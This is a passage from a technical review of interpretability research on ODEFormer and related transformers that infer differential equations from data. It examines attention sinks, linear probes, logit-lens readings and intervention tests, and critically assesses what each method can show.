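where ‖vⱼ‖ is the length of the value vector at the attended point. They credit Kobayashi and colleagues with introducing the same approach. Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to a point whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.2 to a point whose value vector has length 3. In the ordinary map, the first point looks four times as important. In the value-weighted map, it scores 0.08 and the other 0.6.

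Language models often attend heavily to tokens with short value vectors, and the softmax is a likely reason. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the weights must sum to one even when a head has nothing useful to move, so the spare attention goes to an attention sink, a token whose value vector is close to zero. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) defines the phenomenon as a persistent tendency to put disproportionate attention on early positions, often the first, regardless of their meaning, and notes similar patterns in vision models. It identifies components that produce the sink in GPT-2, but other models lack one or another of these components and still have sinks, so there is no universal mechanism.

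In language models, a token's position seems to matter more than its content in determining whether it becomes the attention sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted a fixed token at a chosen place in every training text. When this token came second, it became the sink instead of the first token. When it was about 16 places or more from the start, the first token was the sink.

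Some sinks do affect a head's output, though. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a sink "computationally active" if its value vector is long, because it then adds the same large vector at many positions. Value-weighted attention distinguishes these sinks from those that contribute little.

Measuring vector lengths doesn't solve every problem with attention maps. A vector's length doesn't show what information it carries, two long vectors can cancel each other, and the output projection can stretch one and shrink another. From the second layer on, the vector at point j also contains whatever earlier heads moved there, so a bright column doesn't necessarily mean that the head is using the data at point j. Elhage and colleagues list several ways heads combine across layers that make a simple reading of attention misleading.

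### Heads that follow the trajectory

The ODEFormer project plotted both attention maps and value-weighted attention maps. Some trajectory points were ordinary attention sinks, bright in the attention map but faint in the value-weighted one. Some heads also had patterns that resemble features of the input curve.

Most of the encoder examples come from sigmoids, S-shaped curves that change from one level to another. Head 8 of layer 0 (the project counts layers from 0) appeared to trace the trajectory, with the bright cells in its attention map forming roughly the same curve as the data. Other heads in layer 0 marked the maximum and minimum. A head in layer 2 seemed to follow the slope, which is the curve's derivative. The researchers compare this order to that of vision networks, where early layers respond to simple features and later layers to more complex ones.

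The tracing head is the least convincing of these. When the curve rose from 0 to 1 instead of falling from 1 to 0, the trace still moved with the transition but was no longer accurate. A head that only separated high values from low ones could behave like this. Points before the transition would attend to one part of the trajectory and points after it to another, producing a step in the attention map that looks much like a sigmoid. Testing the head on an oscillating trajectory would help, since tracing the curve and separating high values from low ones would then produce different maps.

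There is a little more evidence for the extremum heads because they also appear in the decoder, on a different kind of system. The decoder reads the data through cross-attention, where the queries come from the formula tokens and the keys and values come from the encoder's output, so each attention map has one row per token and one column per trajectory point. For a two-variable system with sine and cosine solutions, head 12 of decoder layer 5 marked minima and maxima without distinguishing the variables, while head 4 of decoder layer 6 marked them separately for each variable. In this project, the separated pattern was more common and appeared around the middle layers, while the mixed pattern was rare and appeared earlier.

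That order is consistent with the decoder first locating the turning points and then assigning them to the right equation, but two heads on one system are weak evidence for this. The researchers limit their claims to some simple systems. They saw only noise in the attention maps for very steep sigmoids, where ODEFormer's predictions also fail.

### The points that nearly everything attends to

The project's most unusual finding is a class of data points that most formula tokens attend to and that still stand out when attention is weighted by value-vector length. The researchers call them "mostly-attended-to" (MAT) points. Their value vectors are not short, so they fit the description of a computationally active attention sink rather than an idle one.

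For a given number of points, the same point had this status in every system the researchers tried, whatever the number of variables. It lay about 60 per cent of the way along the trajectory (point 15 of 25, for example). The location had seemed random until the researchers switched off a step in ODEFormer's code that selects points at random when an input is very long.

ODEFormer's encoder has no access to position as such, so the fixed place is unlikely to be an artefact of position. d'Ascoli and colleagues left out positional embeddings because each point already includes its time, which preprocessing rescales to run from 1 to 10. If the 25 points were evenly spaced, the fifteenth had a rescaled time of 1 + 14 × 9/24 = 6.25, so "60 per cent along" probably means "at a time slightly above 6". This would also explain the apparent randomness, if the random selection changed the order of the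 columns or the times in the sample. Unevenly spaced points would test this directly, because the fifteenth point would no longer be the one nearest to 6.25.

The researchers tried two changes to the trajectory, using ordinary attention maps.

| Change to the trajectory | Effect on attention |
|---|---|
| None | One mostly-attended point, plus two weaker "candidates" |
| Several points given the same time but different values | All points at that time attract extra attention, which decays from left to right |
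| Value of the mostly-attended point shifted by up to about 0.05 | The point keeps its status |
| Value shifted by more than about 0.05 | Its attention drops and a candidate takes over |

The first change fits the idea that time matters, since points with the same time shared the extra attention. But time can't be the whole explanation, because the shifts in value moved the status without changing the time. A shift of 0.05 is also quite small, given that ODEFormer's training data included random noise of up to 10 per cent of each value. For a value near 1, noise alone could be enough to move the status. Perhaps the relevant heads give more attention to a point near a certain time if it lies on a smooth curve with its neighbours. The project didn't test this, and its report doesn't give the number of systems used to find the 0.05 threshold.

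The researchers considered whether the model might split the trajectory 60:40 and use the marked point as a sink for the second part. They doubted this because attention in some value-weighted maps rises gradually towards the point and falls gradually after it. They also noted that the point had a very low norm in one oscillating system, apparently meaning that the system was close to the origin then. Closeness to the origin can't be the general cause if the same point is marked in systems with quite different trajectories.

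Another possibility is that the point matters more for what the encoder stores there than for its own data. The pattern begins to form in the second encoder layer and strengthens towards the last. By then, attention could have gathered information from the whole trajectory into that point's vector, making it useful to every formula token. A fixed time would suit such a summary because almost every trajectory has a point near it. Heads that mark mathematical features give the mostly-attended point less attention than the rest, even when it is a maximum or minimum. This fits the idea indirectly, since it would make sense if the point's vector no longer mainly described its own position. If the idea is right, probes should recover properties of the whole trajectory better from this vector than from others, but nobody has reported that comparison.

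### A negative diagonal in the weights

The project also examined the matrices that determine what attention moves. Head h maps the vector xⱼ at an attended point to W_O^h W_V^h xⱼ, where W_V^h produces the value vector and W_O^h is the head's part of the output projection. The researchers multiplied each encoder layer's full output matrix by its full value matrix. In all four layers, the diagonal entries of the product were far more negative than the rest, and they became more negative from the first layer to the last.

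A matrix with this diagonal acts partly like −c times the identity, so its output includes a reversed copy of its input. If a point attended only to itself, the layer would change its vector from x to roughly (1 − c)x. The researchers call this self-inhibition and suggest it is linked to the mostly-attended points, which become more pronounced over the same layers. Elhage and colleagues describe something similar in language models, where heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues may delete information.

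This reading has three problems. First, self-inhibition requires points to attend to themselves. If most of them attend to one shared point m instead, the same weights subtract a multiple of xₘ from each of them, which is more like removing a common baseline. Second, the product of the full matrices adds up all 16 heads, each with its own attention map, so it describes the layer's real effect only if those maps are identical. No single head could produce this diagonal as a true multiple of the identity, because each head works with 32 dimensions and the vectors have 512. Third, the project reports that the diagonal appears across different systems, but this adds no evidence because the weights are fixed after training and don't depend on the input.

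### From pictures to tests

Researchers chose nearly all the heads described here by eye, from a few inputs. The encoders of the end-to-end model and ODEFormer each have 64 heads, so a few attention maps may well resemble the curve by chance, particularly if nobody counts the heads whose maps don't. Elhage and colleagues faced the same problem with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. They first noticed the pattern in ordinary text, then tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where normal word patterns couldn't help, and the attention fell where they had predicted. A comparable test of an extremum head would generate many trajectories with turning points at known times and measure how much value-weighted attention lands on them, for that head and for all the others.

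A head could pass that test without affecting the output formula. None of the map studies disabled a head and checked whether the output changed. Van Breda and Acar did intervene on encoder heads, but they used NeSymReS and selected heads by their effect on an operator, so their results don't show what the heads in these maps contribute.

An easy first experiment would be to delete one of the points that receive the most attention and compare the equations produced with and without it. ODEFormer's training data already included trajectories with missing points, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found its accuracy surprisingly insensitive to the number of points, so the shortened input would be familiar to the model. If another point took the deleted point's place and the equation stayed the same, the data at the deleted point would not be essential. To test whether the decoder needs the information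 stored there, researchers would have to keep the input unchanged and replace the point's vector in the encoder's output.

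## Which intermediate quantities can be read from the activations

An attention map can suggest that a head follows the slope of a curve, but if the network computes the slope, it must be somewhere in the activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations*, Slepukhin and colleagues trained probes on ODEFormer to look for the steps of their proposed algorithm, which differentiates the trajectory and then compares the derivative with candidate functions. It is easier to judge how much such probes can establish on simpler transformers, where researchers also changed the quantity they had found and observed the output.

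### Scoring a probe

As a formula, a linear probe's prediction of a quantity q from an activation vector h is

q̂ = a·h + b.

The researcher fits the weights a and the constant b on some inputs, usually by least squares, and scores the probe on others:

R² = 1 − Σ(qᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²,

where q̄ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that gets a negative score. Testing on new inputs is essential. A probe on a vector of 512 numbers has 513 parameters, so it can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if the vectors are random. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether an equation is exponential, the sign of a·h + b gives the answer, and researchers report accuracy instead.

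R² also depends on how much the quantity varies. A probe with a typical error of 0.1 scores 0.99 if the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but 0 if their standard deviation is 0.1. A low score may therefore only mean that the true values varied little across the test set.

### Four criteria for using an intermediate

*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether a transformer uses an intermediate quantity. The transformers in the study predict the next values in a series, not formulas, so the results aren't direct evidence about ODEFormer, but the criteria could apply to any transformer.

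The first experiments used linear regression. Each series has its own slope w between −0.75 and 0.75. The transformer receives pairs x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ..., with y = wx, and then a new x for which it must predict y. The obvious method is to estimate w and multiply it by the new x, which makes w the intermediate quantity. But a network could also predict y₂ correctly from one pair without computing w, by multiplying y₁ by x₂/x₁.

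Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 small transformers on this task, with one to five layers, vectors of 2 to 32 numbers and a single attention head per layer.

| Criterion | Result for w |
|---|---|
| The activations encode the intermediate | Larger models encoded w, mostly linearly; smaller ones often did not |
| Better encoding goes with better predictions | Generally true across models; in the best ones, both improved as the series went on |
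| The intermediate explains almost all the variance of some activation vector | It often explained a large share |
| Changing the intermediate changes the output as the method predicts | 4 models passed, 5 passed partly and 16 failed |

To check whether a network stored some function of w instead of w itself, Kantamneni and colleagues also used a "Taylor probe", which looks for a combination a₁w + a₂w² + … that is a linear function of the activations. A few models showed signs of encoding w², and higher powers added little. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) had earlier presented preliminary evidence that the late layers of transformers trained on linear regression encode the weights nonlinearly. So even in a task this simple, a failed linear probe doesn't rule out that the network encodes the quantity.

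For the third criterion, they ran the probe in reverse, predicting the activations from w and w². They call a good fit weak causal evidence, because it is unclear why a network would have a vector for a number it doesn't use. But this test doesn't change anything in the network, so its evidence is still correlational, though the test is more demanding.

The fourth criterion does involve an intervention. Kantamneni and colleagues used the reverse probe to construct the activation vector for w = 0.5, inserted it into the model, and divided the output by x to recover the w the model had applied. In models that encode w², some outputs matched 0.5 and others −0.5, as expected, since both have the same square. The successes are hard to explain unless those models use their encoding of w. The 16 failures are more ambiguous, because those models may use another method, or the constructed vector may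 have lacked other information the computation required, such as the current x.

### Three ways to predict an oscillator

Kantamneni and colleagues then moved on to a mass on a spring, whose position x obeys

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0,

where ω₀ sets the frequency and γ the damping. The transformer received positions and velocities at regular intervals Δt and predicted the next pair. The equation amounts to a matrix A acting on the pair (x, v), and they compared three numerical methods that use this matrix differently. A linear multistep method combines derivatives from several past steps, and its intermediate is AΔt. A Taylor expansion adds up powers of AΔt, and for this method they probed for the third power. The matrix exponential method multiplies the current pair by e^(AΔt), which gives the next pair exactly. Without damping, and with θ = ω₀Δt, this multiplication is

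xₙ₊₁ = cos θ · xₙ + (sin θ / ω₀) · vₙ

vₙ₊₁ = −ω₀ sin θ · xₙ + cos θ · vₙ.

They again trained 25 models. The results for the undamped oscillator were as follows.

| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activation variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
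| Share of models that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Kantamneni and colleagues intervened by replacing an activation vector with one reconstructed from the intermediate alone, then checked whether the model could still predict the motion. They also reconstructed vectors for a different Δt and checked whether the predictions changed as if the data had that time step. The matrix exponential did best in both tests.

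The scores of 0.66 and 0.67 call for caution, because the network may not use the methods they correspond to. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from e^(AΔt) and probed them for the other two intermediates. The scores were close to those from the real models, probably because e^(AΔt) is a sum of powers of AΔt, so anything that encodes it also partly encodes the other two.

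Kantamneni and colleagues compared only three methods, and two of them, the multistep and Taylor methods, were at a disadvantage because Δt ranged up to a full period of the oscillation, where they are inaccurate. The comparison also omits another exact rule, xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos θ · xₙ − xₙ₋₁, which doesn't use the velocity. Its intermediate, cos θ, is one of the entries of e^(AΔt), so a probe for the matrix exponential would also do fairly well on a network that followed this rule. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use other methods alongside the matrix exponential.

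The evidence that the transformer uses the matrix exponential was much weaker for damped motion. The method's best probe score fell from 0.84 to 0.54, barely ahead of the multistep method at 0.51, and the variance it explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. The paper suggests that the network may use a method that wasn't tested, that it may need less precision as the motion dies away, or that the damped matrices may be harder to encode because they contain more varying numbers. The best-supported case of a transformer using a known numerical method therefore covers only one linear system, with noiseless data and velocities in the input, whereas ODEFormer receives noisy positions and no velocities.

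### Readable but not passed on

The probes did even better in a different arithmetic task, but the intervention contradicted the obvious interpretation of their results. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. For N = 200, B = 16 and digit position D = 1, the answer is 12, because 200 = 12 × 16 + 8. The formula is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B, which suggests that a network would first compute Bᴰ and then N/Bᴰ.

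Three trained models averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of N and B absent from the training data. At the D token, linear probes recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. A linear regression on N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, respectively, so the probes were not just reading the input numbers.

Darade and Thorat then replaced the vectors that the answer positions read from that token with the corresponding ones from another problem. When the other problem differed only in N, and therefore also in the quotient N/Bᴰ, the model's answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The answer positions were evidently getting D from that token and ignoring the quotient, even though a probe could read the quotient almost perfectly. Darade and Thorat limit this conclusion to the route they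 tested, since the network might still compute a quotient later, at the answer positions.

They also probed the networks before training, when the weights were random, and could read some of the intermediates almost as well as after training. A random network already mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can combine enough of these mixtures to approximate quite complicated functions. A good score is therefore more informative if the researcher also reports the score for an untrained network of the same design. Van Breda and Acar similarly found that probes in NeSymReS remained accurate on components outside the operator circuits, and that probes on components inside the circuits were significantly more accurate only for log.

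### The slope of a sigmoid

Slepukhin and colleagues looked for the derivative in ODEFormer with the logistic equation, ẋ = Ax(B − x). Its solution is the sigmoid

x(t) = B / (1 + e^(−AB(t − t₀))),

which is steepest at t₀. The encoder head that seemed to follow the slope, head 7 of layer 2, put most of its value-weighted attention on the steep part of the curve. They noticed this while varying the position and steepness of the transition.

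The logistic equation isn't ideal for this test, because its slope depends only on x. The slope is greatest at x = B/2 and close to zero when x is near 0 or B. A head that attended to values of x near B/2 would therefore produce the same map as one that detected slopes. Every one-variable equation ẋ = f(x) has this problem. In a system with two variables, a trajectory can pass through the same x twice with different slopes, which would distinguish the two explanations.

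Slepukhin and colleagues also trained linear probes on the encoder's activations. The probes predicted the time at which the curve was steepest, but predicted its slope there poorly. The time alone is weak evidence that the activations encode a derivative.

| t | x | Finite difference | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | – | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.190 | 0.197 |
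| 4 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.190 | 0.197 |
| 6 | 0.881 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| 7 | 0.953 | – | 0.045 |

The finite difference at time t is (x(t + 1) − x(t − 1))/2. It correctly peaks at t = 4, but its value there is 8 per cent too low. A network that computed this column would have the slope at every inner point and could pick out the largest.

But there are easier ways to find the time of the steepest point. One is to find where x reaches half its final level. Another is to add up the values of x, since each step of delay replaces a value near 1 with a value near 0. The seven values above add up to 3.5, and 7.5 − 3.5 = 4, the correct time. If the transition happens one step later, the sum falls to 2.57 and the same formula gives 4.93 instead of 5. The sum also works for curves that fall from 1 to 0, with the sign reversed. Averaging is about the simplest thing an attention head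 can do, because it only has to give every point the same weight. The time of the steepest point is then roughly a linear function of the average.

However, the average contains no information about the steepness. With A = 2, the curve is twice as steep at its midpoint, but the seven values still add up to 3.5. If a network only averaged x, probes could read the time from its activations but not the slope, which is the pattern the project found. Nobody has shown that ODEFormer does this, but the possibility makes the successful probe weak evidence that the network computes derivatives. Slepukhin and colleagues themselves point out that one can find the time at which the curve is steepest without calculating the derivative everywhere.

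The project's report offers two explanations for the failure to recover the size of the slope. The probes may have been trained on too little data, or the network may store the size in a more complicated form, such as a separate mantissa and exponent. ODEFormer's rescaling could be a third explanation. In the example, dividing by the starting value and stretching time turns the maximum slope of 0.25 into 3.5. If the observations started one step earlier, the same curve would have a maximum slope of 10.8 after rescaling. A probe for the slope in the original units might therefore be trained to predict a number that the network's input doesn't determine. The report doesn't say which units were used. Curves that start near 1 and fall would mostly avoid the problem.

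It is also not obvious how a transformer would take a derivative. A finite difference gives one point a positive weight and another a negative one, but softmax weights are never negative. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied this restriction in single-layer models that predict a system's next state. With one attention head and nothing else, the models smoothed the data too much whenever the correct rule needed coefficients of both signs. ODEFormer could avoid this problem by combining heads, or by adding a head's output to the point's own vector.

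Noise is probably a bigger obstacle. With 200 points between t = 1 and t = 10 and 5 per cent noise, a slope calculated from two neighbouring points near x = 1 has a typical error of about 1.6. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained ODEFormer with up to twice that much noise, so a network that relied on neighbouring points would often have got a useless answer. If ODEFormer does estimate slopes, it presumably smooths over many points first. Lou and colleagues link its robustness to the absence of explicit derivative calculations in its training, but a network trained that way could still learn to estimate derivatives internally.

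These experiments address only one of Kantamneni and colleagues' criteria, whether the activations encode the derivative, and the result is mixed. It would be fairly easy to test their second criterion by checking whether ODEFormer produces better equations for the trajectories whose slopes a probe recovers most accurately.

### Looking for an internal score

In the other half of the proposed algorithm, the decoder searches by trying functions until one matches the derivative well enough. Beam search doesn't use the data, so any score for the match would have to be in the activations.

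Slepukhin and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the R² between the input trajectory and the one obtained by solving ODEFormer's final equation. They expected the last decoder layer (index 15) to do best because it is closest to the output, but the fourth decoder layer (index 7) did best. Its predictions ranked the equations fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the true scores. But the predictions never fell below about 0.68, even for equations that fit badly, and Slepukhin and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that any layer encodes R² linearly.

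The test set was part of the problem. It contained only one-variable equations from the generator that had produced ODEFormer's training data, and ODEFormer solves most of these well. Almost all the true scores were therefore close to 1. This left the probe few bad fits to learn from, and the correlation of 0.75 mostly measures how well it ranked good fits whose scores hardly differed. A set with as many bad fits as good ones would have been a fairer test.

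The probe's target also doesn't match the hypothesis. The proposed search would need a score for each candidate function, based on how well it matches the derivative. The probe's target was a single score for the finished equation, based on the whole trajectory, and small errors in f can add up to a large error in the trajectory. A network could therefore have scores for the candidate functions without having one for the finished equation.

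A successful probe would also have been hard to interpret, because some trajectories are more difficult than others. For example, ODEFormer fails on very steep sigmoids, so a probe could predict a low R² from the steepness of the curve even if the network hadn't tested any equations. The experiment doesn't support the idea of an internal search, but it doesn't do much to refute it either.

### Eigenvalues and coefficients

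For linear systems with two variables,

ẋ = ax + by

ẏ = cx + dy,

Slepukhin and colleagues considered another possible intermediate, the eigenvalues of the matrix of coefficients:

λ = (a + d)/2 ± √((a − d)²/4 + bc).

The real parts of a linear system's eigenvalues determine whether it grows or decays, and the imaginary parts determine how fast it oscillates. ODEFormer might first infer the eigenvalues from the trajectory and then construct the equations from them. If so, a probe on some of the earlier layers should recover the eigenvalues more accurately than the equations' coefficients.

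To test the eigenvalue hypothesis, Slepukhin and colleagues generated 10,000 systems with coefficients between −2 and 2, and kept the 2,732 for which ODEFormer achieved an R² of at least 0.9. The probes recovered the coefficients better than the eigenvalues, and there was no early layer where the reverse was true. The researchers count this as some evidence against the hypothesis.

Comparing how well linear probes read the coefficients and the eigenvalues gives weak evidence about whether ODEFormer computes the eigenvalues, because the comparison favours the coefficients. ODEFormer must represent the coefficients in some form to output them, and the eigenvalues are a nonlinear function of them. For the system x′ = ax + by, y′ = cx + dy, a linear probe that can read a and d can also read (a + d)/2, but it can't compute the square root in the eigenvalue formula from the coefficients. For example,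 when a = d = 0 and b = 1, the eigenvalues are ±1 for c = 1, both 0 for c = 0, and ±i for c = −1. The larger real part is therefore 1, 0 and 0, and no linear function of c takes those values. A more informative baseline would predict the eigenvalues linearly from the true coefficients. If a probe on the activations did better than that, the eigenvalues would be easier to read linearly from the activations than from the coefficients alone.

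The eigenvalues also wouldn't be enough to determine the equations. The system ẋ = −x, ẏ = −2y has eigenvalues −1 and −2, and so does ẋ = −x + y, ẏ = −2y. A network that worked this way would also need the eigenvectors, which give the directions in which the system grows or decays, but the project doesn't report a probe for them.

### Equation family and dimension

The clearest positive result is for the type of equation. Slepukhin and colleagues trained probes on ODEFormer's activations to distinguish exponential equations, ẋ = ax, from hyperbolic ones, ẋ = ax². The probes' accuracy rose through the encoder and was almost perfect throughout the decoder. This fits their alternative hypothesis that ODEFormer classifies equations by patterns in the data.

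The two families are easy to tell apart, though. For an exponential solution, log |x| is a straight line in time, while for a hyperbolic one it always curves upwards. With three equally spaced observations, the sum

log |x₁| − 2 log |x₂| + log |x₃|

is zero for the exponential and positive for the hyperbolic. This is a weighted sum of logarithms, and the learned number tokens can make logarithms easy to read. A linear probe with access to all three token vectors might thus do well before the first encoder layer. The rise in accuracy through the encoder could simply mean that attention had brought several points together in one vector. A probe on the raw input or on an untrained encoder would help to settle this, but the project reports neither.

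Probes could identify the family of the exponential examples almost every time, but ODEFormer reached an R² of 0.5 or more for only 40 per cent of them. Either the decoder didn't use the family information properly or the errors arose elsewhere, perhaps in the constants.

A probe that distinguished one-variable from two-variable systems was fairly accurate in the decoder, after a dip in the first three decoder layers, but fell short of the near-perfect score that Slepukhin and colleagues had expected. The dimension is clear from the input, because the embedder fills unused coordinates with padding. The decoder also needs it to output one equation per variable, with a separator in between. Slepukhin and colleagues suggest that the decoder may not need to represent the dimension linearly by that stage. ODEFormer itself sometimes outputs the wrong number of equations, for unknown reasons. If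 linear probes have trouble with something so basic, their failure to find an R² score or the eigenvalues is less surprising and is weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent those quantities.

### Training on derivatives

Researchers can also approach the derivative hypothesis by training a network to predict derivatives and checking whether it writes better equations. *DDOT* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second decoder to a model much like ODEFormer. One decoder writes the differential equation and the other predicts the derivative at each point of the trajectory. The training program computes the correct derivatives by substituting each state into the equation that generated the data. The total loss is the sum of the two decoders' losses, so the shared encoder has to keep the information each decoder needs.

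Chang and colleagues tested DDOT on ODEBench, d'Ascoli and colleagues' collection of 63 known systems, at six noise levels including zero. They counted how often the predicted equation had an R² above 0.9. Starting from the original initial state, DDOT beat ODEFormer by an average of 4.58 percentage points. From a new initial state, the average gain was 1.62 points, but on noiseless data DDOT did slightly worse, scoring 0.194 against ODEFormer's 0.210.

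These differences are small in absolute terms. The published scores are all multiples of 1/62, so 0.194 and 0.210 correspond to 12 and 13 systems. The average gains are about three systems from the original state and one from a new state. Chang and colleagues also introduced a measure that compares the divergence of the true and predicted equations (how quickly nearby trajectories spread apart) over a grid of states. They report an improvement of 3.55 per cent, a fall in the average from about 2.83 to 2.80.

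If the gain is real, it suggests that learning derivatives helps a model of this kind, and that ODEFormer's ordinary training doesn't provide the full benefit. ODEFormer's encoder might still contain a rough estimate of the derivative, which DDOT's extra training makes more accurate. The extra task could also help for a reason unrelated to slopes, since it gives the encoder a correct answer to learn from at every point of the trajectory, in addition to the equation. Chang and colleagues compare DDOT with ODEFormer and two older methods, but not with the same model trained without its second decoder, so other differences in training may account for part of the gain.

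Even DDOT might not use the derivative as an intermediate step toward the equation, since its equation decoder never receives the derivative decoder's output. The encoder might pass on smoothed positions, which the derivative decoder uses to compute the slopes and the equation decoder uses in some other way.

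## How the decoder settles on signs, operators and constants

The decoder goes back to the encoder's output for every token it writes. Each decoder layer first uses self-attention to collect information from the formula tokens written so far. Cross-attention then brings in information about the data, and an MLP block processes the result. In symbols, cross-attention computes

output at token i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V zⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ((W_Q hᵢ)·(W_K zⱼ) / √d).

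Here hᵢ is the decoder's vector at position i in the formula, and zⱼ is the encoder's output vector for data point j. Within a layer, the keys W_K zⱼ and values W_V zⱼ are the same for every token, and only the query W_Q hᵢ changes. The decoder can therefore attend to different data points for a sign than for the digits of a constant. NeSymReS's cross-attention maps are harder to read than ODEFormer's because its zⱼ are ten pooled vectors, so no column corresponds to a single data point.

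### Token scores from a middle layer

The decoder normally computes token scores only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same final step to a middle layer l:

logits at layer l = W_U · Norm(h_l),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the model's final normalisation. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, this amounts to setting everything the later layers would add to zero.

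The scores are meaningful only if the middle layer already uses the output's coordinates, because each token's score is the dot product of the vector with that token's row of W_U. If a layer stored "minus" in some other direction, and a later layer moved it onto the row for −, the lens would miss the sign until then. Belrose and colleagues found that in some language models (BLOOM and OPT 125M), the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured certain tokens at most layers, compared with the model's final output. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a linear map to h_l and adds a constant, both trained separately for each layer to match the final output.

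The exploratory project on ODEFormer used the plain logit lens. Both lenses are designed mainly for transformers that normalise the input to each block but not the running sum itself. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite the original 2017 transformer, which does normalise the sum, and don't say whether ODEFormer departs from it. Even when a lens is reliable, later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

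### A decaying exponential, layer by layer

The project applied the lens to ẋ = −ax, whose solution is a decaying exponential, because ODEFormer writes only six tokens for it. For a = 0.5, these would be mul, −, 5000, E-4, x and an end marker. ODEFormer has no subtraction operator and uses negative coefficients instead, so the difference between growth and decay comes down to one sign token. (The sign + is a different token from the operator add.) With two beams and a temperature of 0.1, which keeps the sampling close to the most likely tokens, the researchers saw roughly this sequence:

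| Decoder layers | Tokens with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| First few | The previous token, except after a constant |
| Following layers | Probability spread over several tokens |
| Layer 6, at the sign | + for both growing and decaying systems |
| Layer 8, at the sign | − for decaying systems, still + for growing ones |
| Last few | One confident choice, except for the constant |

The layers appear to be numbered from 0 within the decoder. Language models also commonly spread first and narrow later, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

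In the first layers, the lens probably repeats the previous token because the vector at each position starts out as that token's embedding and has changed little, not because the decoder is predicting a repeat. If the rows of W_U resemble the input embeddings, the lens will return that token, much as it does in BLOOM and OPT.

To explain the switch from + to −, the researchers suggest that ODEFormer leans towards + because most numbers in its training data were positive. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a tuned lens and found a similar pattern in language models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. When the model classified the sentiment of a text, "positive" ranked highest on average until the last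 layer.

NeSymReS also seems to have defaults for operators. Van Breda and Acar replaced the activations of the whole encoder with averages from datasets in which another operator had taken the place of +. This reduced the share of cases in which + was the decoder's first choice from 93 to 16 per cent, but + was still among its top three choices in 99 per cent. They attribute this to the large share of additions in the training data.

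Nobody has checked the equivalent explanation for ODEFormer's signs. d'Ascoli and colleagues give a range of 0.05 to 20 for the constants in training and mention negative coefficients, but they don't say how common these are. Counting the signs in the generator's output would be an easy way to find out.

The lens could also produce the switch. Suppose it adds 3 to the score of + at every layer, while the evidence for − grows from 1 at layer 5 to 4 at layer 8. The lens would rank − first only at layer 8, although layer 5 already distinguished decay from growth. To remove the offset, one could take the score of − minus the score of + for a decaying system and subtract the same difference for a growing one. The first layer where the result differs from zero would be a better estimate of when the sign becomes available.

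The project reports less about operators than about signs. In prefix notation, the first operator commits the decoder to the shape of the whole expression, while a mantissa can only be followed by an exponent. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token answer needs more layers than the rest, so one might expect the decoder to settle on an operator such as mul in a later layer than an exponent such as E-4, which would be simple to check.

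### Testing the proposed causes of the sign

In the layers where a sign first appeared, the researchers found three heads whose cross-attention ran from the largest trajectory values to the smallest, or the reverse. They consider this pattern key to determining the sign. This could work because a head that always attends to the largest values would retrieve early points from a decaying system and late points from a growing one, and the times stored with those points would indicate the direction of change.

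But an exponential either rises throughout or falls throughout, so a head that attends by time produces the same gradient as one that attends by size. There is also a simpler way to get the sign. After rescaling, every exponential starts at 1. A later value of 0.95 has the exponent token E-4, and 1.05 has E-3, so on clean data one later point is enough to tell decay from growth.

Researchers could test these heads by running ODEFormer on a decaying system and replacing the heads' outputs with those from a system growing at the same rate. If the heads determine the sign, the model should write + without changing the rest of the formula, and the same replacement in other heads should have much less effect. Van Breda and Acar looked for operator circuits only in the encoder, so their patching doesn't show whether these decoder heads determine the sign.

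Gupta and colleagues used a related test to find where a model makes a decision. They took the vector at the answer position while Pythia-6.9B processed a sentiment question, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still chose a letter from A to D after a swap in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in a later one. In ODEFormer, one could copy the vector at the sign position from a run on a growing system into a run on a decaying one, one layer at a time. Copying in early layers should have little effect, since later cross-attention can still read the decaying data. The first layer at which the copy makes the model write + would show where the sign is settled, without relying on the lens.

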